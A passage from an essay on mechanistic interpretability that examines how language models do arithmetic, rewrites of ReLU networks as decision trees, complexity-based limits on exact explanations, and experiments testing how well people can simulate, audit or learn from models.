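A few months earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had described arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models as a "bag of heuristics". On this account, each important neuron slightly raises the logits of answers that fit a partial rule. One neuron in the 8-billion-weight Llama model responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the logits of 158 and many wrong answers. Other neurons respond to different ranges or to numbers with a particular remainder, and the right answer gets the highest logit because it fits the most rules or fits them most strongly.

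The researchers first identified the parts of the Llama model that matter for arithmetic. With everything else set to its average, these parts kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. For each of the four arithmetic operations, the researchers then compared the 3,200 most important neurons with a list of rules. They counted a match if the sums that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covered, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. The 96% figure is evidence that the identified parts are involved in arithmetic, but it does not show that the rules explain what those parts do.

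Turning off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The account predicts this, since several rules support each answer. It explained mistakes less well. The researchers expected that too few rules might apply to the sums the model got wrong, but these sums had slightly more neurons associated with them than the sums it got right. Those neurons promoted the right answer a little less strongly. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find natural rather than how the model works.

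The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron whose input follows a wave of period 10 in *a* + *b*, with its peak at 8, responds most strongly to sums that end in 8. Both the wave and the rule "the answer ends in 8" can describe this neuron. Many such neurons with different peaks would cover a circle in the same way that the ten character-count features cover their curve. Under either account, turning off the neurons that respond to one ending would mainly harm the model's answers to sums with that ending, so the experiment that removes one rule at a time is not evidence against the helix.

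The two accounts do differ on whether the neurons carry out one organised procedure. For GPT-J, the helix is a good reason to think that many of the rules belong together. That reason is weaker for Llama, the model on which Nikankin and colleagues concentrated, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less effect there. They think Llama probably uses a modified method. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, to degrees that vary by model.

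Later work has confirmed the wave patterns more clearly than how models use them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found nearly equivalent wave patterns across several families of models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used the pattern to read numbers from most models almost perfectly, though OLMo 2 32B did not fit it. Adjusting imprecise number representations to match the pattern also improved the models' arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns appear everywhere, but that models with similar patterns can differ fundamentally in how those patterns function. Finding the same circles in a new model therefore doesn't show that it adds in the same way.

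### What the geometry lets people foresee

The formula makes some of GPT-J's mistakes easy to understand. When the model gives a wrong number, its answer is 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Answers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles for periods 2, 5 and 10, and are only 36° apart on the circle for period 100. If all four circles counted equally and the right answer scored 4, an answer wrong by 10 would score 3.81, while one wrong by 1 would score only about 1.12.

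Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless first suspected that the model was failing to carry, as in adding 27 and 35 and getting 52. If so, answers that were 10 too small should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but the difference was not significant. They then examined the logits and found the period of 10, along with a slight preference for smaller answers. So the helix made these errors understandable, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not use it to predict them.

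The explanation does not extend to all addition. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work showing that errors in much longer sums, such as those with ten digits, tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a boundary between digits. For sums of three numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) distinguishes carrying errors, which stay close to such boundaries, from errors that scatter more widely. Someone who knew only that language models confuse answers 10 apart would mispredict these errors.

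For line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues report using the geometry to make a correct prediction about the inside of the model. After finding one head that rotated the curve, they expected to find others, because a single head could not produce the curvature they saw in the combined output. Someone without the geometry would have had little reason to expect this. But as with the 432-parameter network, knowing the task is enough to predict most of the model's normal behaviour.

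A small fitting error can also have large effects. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and found that it explained 99.7% of their variation. But when they used positions on this line to add numbers, they got fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Similarly, 5% of the variation lies outside the six dimensions of the character curve, and we can't tell from its size alone whether it matters. The helix also leaves out structure that matters for other numerical tasks. In three of five such tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, it had less effect than general-purpose dimensions did.

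Gurnee and colleagues list further gaps in their geometric description. They did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles documents whose width changes or words made of several tokens. These cases would probably worry an auditor more than small errors on ordinary prose.

No one can check the curve on every input either. Running a model on all 10,000 two-digit sums is easy, but this only checks its answers under one wording of the question. Most of the experiments on the helix itself used samples of 100 pairs of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token passages, and neither the curve nor the helix has a compact proof that covers the untested cases. An auditor can repeat the experiments on models with public weights and look for strings like @@ that cause errors, but failing to find one would not show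 that none exists.

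## When the network's own function is the only exact description

Eleven of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network still have no formula, and nobody knows whether short ones exist. If a feature has no description shorter than itself, its own function is its only exact description. People can still rewrite that function in other forms, some of which look much more like explanations than a list of weights does.

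### ReLU networks as decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) converts a ReLU network into such a tree by asking, one neuron at a time, whether the neuron is on, meaning that its total is positive. Once we know which neurons are on, the output is given by a linear formula, as in the wedges of the ten-parameter network. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which contains one of these formulas. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) has a tree that reproduces it exactly.

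The two-neuron network that compares *a* and *b* can be written as a small decision tree, which first checks whether 2*a* − 2*b* is positive and then whether 3*b* − 3*a* is.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Logit for "different" |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 6*a* − 6*b* |
| Off | On | 6*b* − 6*a* |
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | On | Impossible |

This tree helps, because the unequal weights have already cancelled and the reader can see that the logit is six times the gap.

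Now add a second layer with one neuron, neuron 3, which receives 3 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 − 3 and is therefore on when "different" exceeds "same". The tree's test for neuron 3 depends on which first-layer neurons are on. If only neuron 1 is on, the tree tests whether 6*a* − 6*b* − 3 is positive, and if only neuron 2 is on, it tests whether 6*b* − 6*a* − 3 is positive. The tree now has eight leaves. Neurons 1 and 2 can't both be on, which rules out two leaves, and neuron 3 can't be on when the others are off, which rules out a third.

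Each extra neuron doubles the number of leaves. Aytekin points out that 64 neurons in the first layer give 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Most may be impossible. If the network has only two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions.

Additional layers can make the number of real pieces grow exponentially too. Suppose a layer has the neurons ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*x* − ½), and its output is twice the first minus four times the second. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer in effect folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length. Feeding the output into an identical layer gives two peaks and four linear pieces. Ten such layers have only 20 neurons but produce 1,024 pieces, all of which occur. Yet "fold and stretch ten times"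 describes the whole network, so a network with a very long tree can still have a short description.

Aytekin also converted a network with four hidden neurons, trained to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5, into a tree. The tree has 16 leaves, and five remain after the contradictory ones are removed.

| Input *x* | Output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
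| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

As Aytekin notes, the uneven boundaries show that the network has not learned the symmetry of squaring. From this small table, a reader can also predict that the network will give about 14.5 for the input 5, where the right answer is 25, and that it will give negative outputs for inputs between about −0.12 and 0.21, although squares are never negative. The tree is longer than the network, though. It stores 14 numbers and the network stores 13. For a second network, which sorts points into two crescent shapes, the tree stores 39 numbers and the network 15. The tree's advantage is that it needs fewer calculations for each answer.

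Rewriting a network as an exact decision tree doesn't help a reader if the tree has more leaves than anyone could look at. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) describe a special kind of network in which *M* neurons represent a tree with 2*ᴹ* leaves, and they count this as a strength of the network. The network is a compressed form of the tree, so writing out the tree gives a much longer description of the same function.

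Researchers still present such conversions as explanations. The full title of *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) includes the phrase "ground truth explanations", which is fair if it means only that the tree gives the same outputs as the network. The tree can be both exact and finite only if the network's activation functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does. Many language models use smooth functions, for which Aytekin's construction gives every neuron infinitely many branches, and Aytekin concedes that this might not be useful. Approximating a smooth function with straight pieces keeps the tree finite but makes it inexact, and may require a great many pieces.

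### Counting functions and descriptions

We can show by counting that some features have no short description in any form. Suppose a feature is either on or off, depending on ten yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a table of 1,024 bits describes the feature completely, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables.

There are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 strings are shorter than 1,000 bits, and each can describe at most one function. So fewer than one in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions has a description that short, even though a 999-bit description would save only 25 of the 1,024 bits.

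The argument works for English, algebra or any programming language, as long as people choose the language before they see the function. Anyone who chooses afterwards can give the function a one-letter name, but the dictionary that defines the name must then contain the function's whole table. The length of the shortest program that computes a function is its Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. For a small feature, the translator may be longer than the rest of the program, so the length of the description again depends on what the reader already knows.

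Almost all functions would need long descriptions even if we tolerated some errors. A description that may be wrong for up to a tenth of the inputs can stand for many functions, but fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰. By the same count, all but one function in 2²⁴ would still need at least 520 bits, about half the length of the table.

### What a simpler explanation gets wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation of an AI system as a simpler function that imitates the model, and it measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Its main theorem states that any explanation whose complexity is below the model's by more than a fixed constant gives a different output from the model for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's program would be shorter than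 the shortest program for that function, which is impossible.

This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or by how much. Rao adds that the worst error must be at least the smallest possible difference between a correct output and any other. For a yes-or-no feature, this again means only that the explanation is wrong at least once. Both a useless explanation and one that fails for one input in a trillion meet that condition.

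Rao's stronger claim about random yes-or-no functions is false as stated. Rao claims that almost any explanation shorter than the full table must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. For the ten-input feature, an explanation could list the first 614 outputs and use one more bit to record whether "on" or "off" is more common among the other 410. That takes 615 bits and is wrong for at most 205 inputs, or 20%. The counting in Rao's proof works only for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table.

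Rao's theorem compares an explanation with the shortest program for the model's function, which can be far shorter than the model's weights. The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, but its answers follow a rule that fits in a sentence, and the theorem does not rule out a short, perfectly accurate explanation of those answers. The network's 1.4 million logits are a different function, and nobody has a short exact formula for them. The length of an exact description therefore depends partly on which outputs it has to reproduce.

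Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for using simple models in high-stakes decisions, made a related point in 2019 without the mathematics. She reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model as well. The two would be equal as functions, but one could still be much easier to use. For example, the network that compares two digits can be described by four lines of arithmetic or by the statement "it answers 'different' if the gap is more than a half", and both give the same answer for every input. Rudin's argument is strongest for models that have no easier equivalent description.

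Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to show when an easier form is impossible. They prove that an AI system cannot combine a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. Their inequality, leaving out a constant and some small logarithmic terms, is

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the output.

The surprise is the number of extra bits needed to identify the correct output from the AI's probabilities, and it is small if the AI performs well. A computer can calculate those probabilities from a completely faithful explanation. With the explanation and the extra bits that identify the output, the computer can reproduce it, so together they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that produces the output from the input.

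Suppose a correct answer takes at least 10,000 bits to describe even when the question is known, and the surprise is 2,000 bits. The explanation then needs about 8,000 bits, or about 1,100 characters of plain text, which is less than a page. The inequality can hardly ever require an explanation longer than the output itself, since an output can be described by writing it out. It requires no explanation for a yes-or-no answer and a long one for a large image. Applying the inequality to many outputs at once might give a stronger result. As it stands, it does not show that a faithful explanation of a chatbot's replies would be too long to read.

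Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This advice is sensible whether or not it follows from the theorem. They acknowledge that their result applies only to completely faithful explanations and does not account for how long a program takes to run.

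Running time matters a great deal in judging a description. A training script for the 113-hour network, including its random seed, would fit in a few thousand characters. On a computer that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the script would reproduce every weight and therefore every logit. Kolmogorov's measure counts only the length of a program, not its running time, so by that measure the script is an excellent description of the network, but a person who reads it learns nothing about circles or frequencies.

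### Understanding the recipe but not the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) think the training recipe may be a better thing to understand than the trained network. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained result has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it, vary it and use it for new problems. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a compact description is, at least so far, necessary for meaningful understanding.

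Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody has found a comparable set of rules. People have written many books of advice, and each new rule improves a player's game a little, but there are always more rules that matter. Lillicrap and Kording expect vision and language to resemble Go because the world is full of details that do not follow from anything else. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. A network can't derive these facts from a general principle, so its weights have to store them.

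They expect the same difficulty with brains and doubt an analogy with gases that people sometimes use to argue the opposite. A few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe a gas very well, although nobody could list what each atom is doing. But the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique.

Their argument about artificial networks concerns everything a network knows, and it is weaker for single features. A long description can still be comprehensible. A list of facts about balloons can't be shortened much, but each entry is easy to understand, as in a telephone directory. A feature like one of the dense neurons in the 432-parameter network is harder to understand, because its value depends on all the other neurons at once and there are no separate entries to look up.

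The recipe also leaves out most of what an auditor wants to know. Wu and colleagues used one recipe for all 100 of their permutation networks, and no one could have predicted from the recipe alone which 45 would fail to fit their account. Recipes are more useful for predicting how changes in training will affect a network, which is the kind of understanding Lillicrap and Kording value.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest the demanding standard that a good description of a trained network should let people write a working network directly, without training. Researchers have since done this for a few small tasks, including modular multiplication and finding the second-largest number. Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may also find compact descriptions of larger networks, or prove that none exist.

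### Short rules without shortcuts

Even a short description may not let anyone skip the computation. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by carrying out all its steps. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that change colour together. At each step, a cell becomes black in either of two cases:

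- its left neighbour is black, and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are white
- its left neighbour is white, and the cell itself or its right neighbour is black

The rule is easy to learn, but nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps.

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) studies minimal systems that can learn and finds them "fundamentally connected" to computational irreducibility. His publisher, Wolfram Media, summarizes the essay's picture of machine learning as "less about hidden design and more about sampling complexity". On this view, training keeps whatever computation happens to work, and there may be no simpler account of how a trained network works than running it.

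The small networks studied so far give little support to the strongest version of this view. Running a feedforward network once is quick, so shortcuts matter mainly for questions about many inputs. For the largest-of-four networks, the cubic proof established high accuracy over all the inputs with about as much arithmetic as running the network on four of them, so those networks are reducible for at least one important question. But researchers chose these tasks because the mathematics was simple, and nothing comparable exists for a language model.

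### Why trained networks are not typical functions

The counting argument applies to functions picked at random, but training does not pick functions at random. A random function's outputs for some inputs contain no information about its outputs for the others, so a network trained on part of the table could only guess the rest. The 113-hour network trained on 30% of the pairs and eventually got the others right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that any network generalises only to the extent that it picks up regularities in its training data, and that regularity is the same thing as compressibility.

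This is a good reason to expect some structure in any network that does well on new inputs. But some of the network may still be unstructured, since a network can generalise on some inputs and memorise others, and people may not recognise the structure that is there. For example, the multiplication network seemed to need all 56 frequencies, but four stood out once Nguyen listed the numbers in order of their logarithms.

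That case also shows why failing to find a short description proves very little. As Rao notes, no computer program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function. Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematicians working from any fixed set of axioms cannot prove that a particular object above a certain length is incompressible, although nearly all long objects are. Researchers could still prove that a feature has no short description of some restricted kind, such as a sum of a few waves. The flat spectrum came close to such a result, but only for the usual order of the numbers.

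Approximations are much more useful for structured functions than for random ones. Five coefficients capture most of the variation in the 113-hour network's logits, but so few numbers could not approximate a random table as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. That choice can determine whether an approximation counts as accurate. The straight line, for example, fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly but got most of the sums wrong.

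### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hope behind mechanistic interpretability as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that if an intelligent system contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class", people can understand everything important for its behaviour. The weak version replaces "everything important" with "most important behaviour". They leave it to others to define the class.

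The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect what a network does but which no explanation could make understandable to people. People lack many of the concepts that networks use, but some of these are not alien, because people could learn them with effort and a good explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They argue that the field needs it, because researchers who cannot understand most of a model's concepts have little to work with. That need is a reason to investigate the principle, but it is not evidence that the principle is true. They also offer an analogy, which they credit to the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class.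 They allow people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools.

The analogy only partly supports the principle. A person with enough paper can imitate any network by doing its arithmetic, but this shows only that people can work out an output by hand. Someone could do this for years without being able to predict the next result before calculating it. The principle requires people to understand what they are calculating, which is outside the scope of the theory of computation.

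It is also unclear what would refute the principle. If people fail to understand a feature, a supporter can always reply that they need more time or a better explanation, or that the feature is not important. Experiments can settle whether a feature is important. Keane's experiments on the 432-parameter network, for example, showed that its unexplained neurons matter. The strongest evidence against the principle would probably be a feature that has a large effect on behaviour, that researchers have failed to describe in many mathematical vocabularies, and that people cannot predict even after training on thousands of examples. A few such features would count against the strong version. The weak version would survive unless they accounted for much of what networks do, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a convincing case against it should make researchers reconsider their direction.

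### Studying a feature that has no short description

If a feature has no description shorter than a table of its values, people can still measure how often it is active, what range of values it takes and which inputs affect it. These facts are enough to expose some false claims, such as the claim that the feature depends on only three of its ten inputs. But they do not help with prediction. If the table is random, a person who has seen 1,023 of its 1,024 entries still has to guess the last one.

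Researchers can also study the feature's causes and effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, require three things before they say that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- Removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
- Inserting the information from another input can make the network treat the present input as if it had the property.

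All three refer to a property that somebody has already identified, so they are difficult to apply to a nameless feature. But the experiments do not require a name. Researchers can set the feature to zero, or copy its value from one input to another, and record which answers change.

Limits on a feature's behaviour may be the most useful thing to know about it. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*x* − 3*y* + 1.5*z* − 0.5), where *x*, *y* and *z* come from parts of the network that nobody understands. If each of them always lies between 0 and 1, the neuron's value lies between 0 and 3. If the neuron adds 0.5 times its value to one answer's logit and 0.1 times its value to another's, it can change the gap between the two logits by at most (0.5 − 0.1) × 3 = 1.2. When one answer leads the other by more than 1.2, switching the neuron off cannot reverse their order.

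An auditor can check this in a minute without knowing what *x*, *y* and *z* represent. The proofs for the largest-of-four networks used the same kind of reasoning, and their bounds loosened quickly when several steps each had to allow for the worst case. In a network with many layers, the bound may be too loose to rule anything out.

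## Experiments on what people can do with exact descriptions

We would have to test people to learn whether an auditor would really check such a bound correctly in a minute. Several research teams have given people a complete and correct description of a simple system and measured whether they could calculate its output, predict its behaviour or catch its mistakes. The systems were small classifiers, a formula for apartment prices and the rules for a simulated robot, so the results apply to features inside networks only by analogy.

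### Working out an output by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested Lipton's idea of simulatability on 1,000 people recruited online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person saw three trained models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a very small ReLU network. The models answered "yes" or "no" from two to five inputs, which had names like *a* and *b* so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

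For the tree, participants followed a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that required only arithmetic. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. This time participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
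| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone guessing would answer each question correctly half the time and both correctly a quarter of the time. Participants did better than chance at the network's arithmetic, but after the small change their answers were statistically indistinguishable from guesses.

On one worksheet in the paper, working out the effect of the change could take very little work. The inputs are −85 and −17. In the last layer before the answer, one neuron is always off and the other two receive totals of about −221 and −85, so ReLU turns both into zero and the answer is "no". Changing the first input to −89 lowers both totals further, so the answer is still "no". All the numbers needed to see this were on the page, but participants had to think to check how far each neuron was from switching on.

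Slack and colleagues also counted the operations in each calculation, including comparisons and memory look-ups. In one tree, reaching an answer five levels down takes 17 operations, and ten levels down takes 32. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell as well, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. The regressions and networks covered a narrower range of operation counts, which may have hidden any effect.

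Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. That figure is rough because they had no trees or regressions of that size for comparison. Accuracy will still fall as the number of operations grows, since a person who makes mistakes on 1% of operations will complete 100 correctly only 37% of the time. On this evidence, few people would get the few hundred multiplications of the largest-of-four network right on the first attempt.

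### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A person can predict a model's output well and still not notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured these two abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, which multiplies each property of an apartment by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

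In the first three experiments, some participants were given a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others were given a model with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only the prices it predicted. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

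Participants in the first experiment practiced on ten apartments, then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who could see two coefficients came closest. Their formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which is easy to remember. In a pilot study for a later experiment, people who had seen this version gave estimates for new apartments that were close to the model's before they saw the model's price. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the coefficients.

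Eight coefficients had the opposite effect. People who could see all eight predicted the model's prices worse than any other group, including those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. A formula with eight multiplications is still very short. Perhaps people without coefficients developed a rough sense of the model's prices from the practice apartments, while people with eight tried to calculate and lost track.

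Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it prices these apartments far too high. One invented apartment has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 350 square feet. The two-input formula prices it $262,000 higher than a one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet.

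In the first two experiments, the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms too high, and people who could see its coefficients corrected this error less than people who saw only its prices. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients did not significantly affect how far people departed from the model's price. But people with any version of the model overpriced that apartment compared with a group that had no model.

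In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they were shown the model, and those who saw the coefficients no longer did worse than the others. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had been distracting people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a notice in red that the apartment was unusual. Among participants who didn't see the notice, those shown the coefficients again did worse. When the notice was present, both groups did about equally well and departed further from the model's price.

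The researchers could easily see from the coefficients that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. So the formula contained enough information for people to catch the error if they looked for one, but the participants were trying to price apartments and had no particular reason to ask where the formula would fail.

Unlike an auditor, who may have a wrong description of a network, the participants had a correct description of a model that was wrong about apartments. Visible coefficients might still help a person reject a false claim about the model, such as that it takes bedrooms into account, but the experiments did not test this.

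### Judging what a rule guarantees

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, ran an experiment that comes closer to an auditor's work. They asked people whether a set of rules guaranteed that a simulated robot team would succeed. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities may change over time. G[470,491](*z* < 1.69) means that *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. F[470,491](*z* < 1.69) means only that *z* is below 1.69 at some moment in that period.

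Researchers often call such formulas interpretable because every symbol has a definite meaning. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the formulas.

In the experiment, the rules governed the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to reach the flag, bring it home and avoid the red players, who stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Suppose the rules require blue to reach the flag within ten steps and be home within twenty, but do not forbid entering a red player's square. A plan that goes through that square can obey the rules and still lose. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed plans that lose.

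The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such languages. Thirteen counted as familiar with the field. Everyone learned the game and the notation, then practised with feedback before judging 30 sets of rules. The rules came in three formats: the raw formula, an English translation with each condition on its own indented line, and a decision tree. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed payment.

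On average, they judged 13.6 of the 30 correctly, or 45%. This is better than choosing among three answers at random. But half of the rule sets in the experiment were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have averaged 15.

People were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one. A single losing plan is enough to show that rules are inadequate, so inadequate rules should often have been easier to judge, but people have to look for a losing plan to find one.

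Participants preferred the English version, but neither it nor the tree made them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Shorter and less nested rules didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although the range of lengths was small (17 to 49 symbols) and the results leaned slightly towards more errors on complex rules. A short description in plain English can still be hard to use when the question is about everything the description permits.

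People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. They were also highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An auditor with this problem could not use their own confidence to decide which conclusions to recheck.

Lack of practice may partly explain the experts' poor performance, since they usually work with specifications at a higher level and rarely check them by hand. Siu and colleagues think that training from fields where people look for broken rules, such as auditing and quality assurance, might help more than further training in logic. They also suggest asking people to pick the valid rules from several sets, and showing them examples of the plans that a set of rules allows.

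People seem to do better when they have to judge only one case. In an earlier experiment by Greenman, Saarinen and others, students and researchers with training in a related logic decided whether one sequence of events obeyed a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, though still less accurate on sequences that broke the formula. The comparison is loose, because everyone in the earlier experiment had training and there were only two possible answers. But the result is consistent with the idea that working out what a network does for one input is easier than knowing what it does for all of them.

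### Learning a concept that has no name

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which collected more than 2,100 responses, found that explanations based on prototypes, or representative examples, helped people predict how a model would respond to a changed input, for both text and tables of data. LIME, a method that approximates a model near a single input with a simple formula, helped with tables. Neither kind of explanation describes the whole model exactly.

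In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught people entirely through examples. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing itself and plays better than any person. The researchers wanted to know whether it had concepts that human players lack, and whether the best human players could learn them.

They represented each concept as a vector **v**, a list of numbers with one entry for each neuron in a layer. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. If **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations at step *t* of the preferred continuation, and **z**ₜ⁻ is the list for a worse one, the vector has to satisfy

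**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ > **v** · **z**ₜ⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Among the vectors that meet this condition, the researchers looked for one with few entries different from zero. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. This fixes exactly which continuations score higher, but the layers they used have 16,384 neurons each, and nobody could read a chess idea from the numbers.

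The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Their search produced far too many vectors, and some represented familiar ideas or worked in only one position, so they applied two filters.

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, helped less. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, the researchers kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduced its vector better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the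 original set.

The teachability filter partly answers Hewitt and colleagues' complaint that researchers ignore what people can learn, though it measured what another network could learn.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a vector, a name or a label showing which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

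| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn and exposing the king, and then retreats the bishop to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

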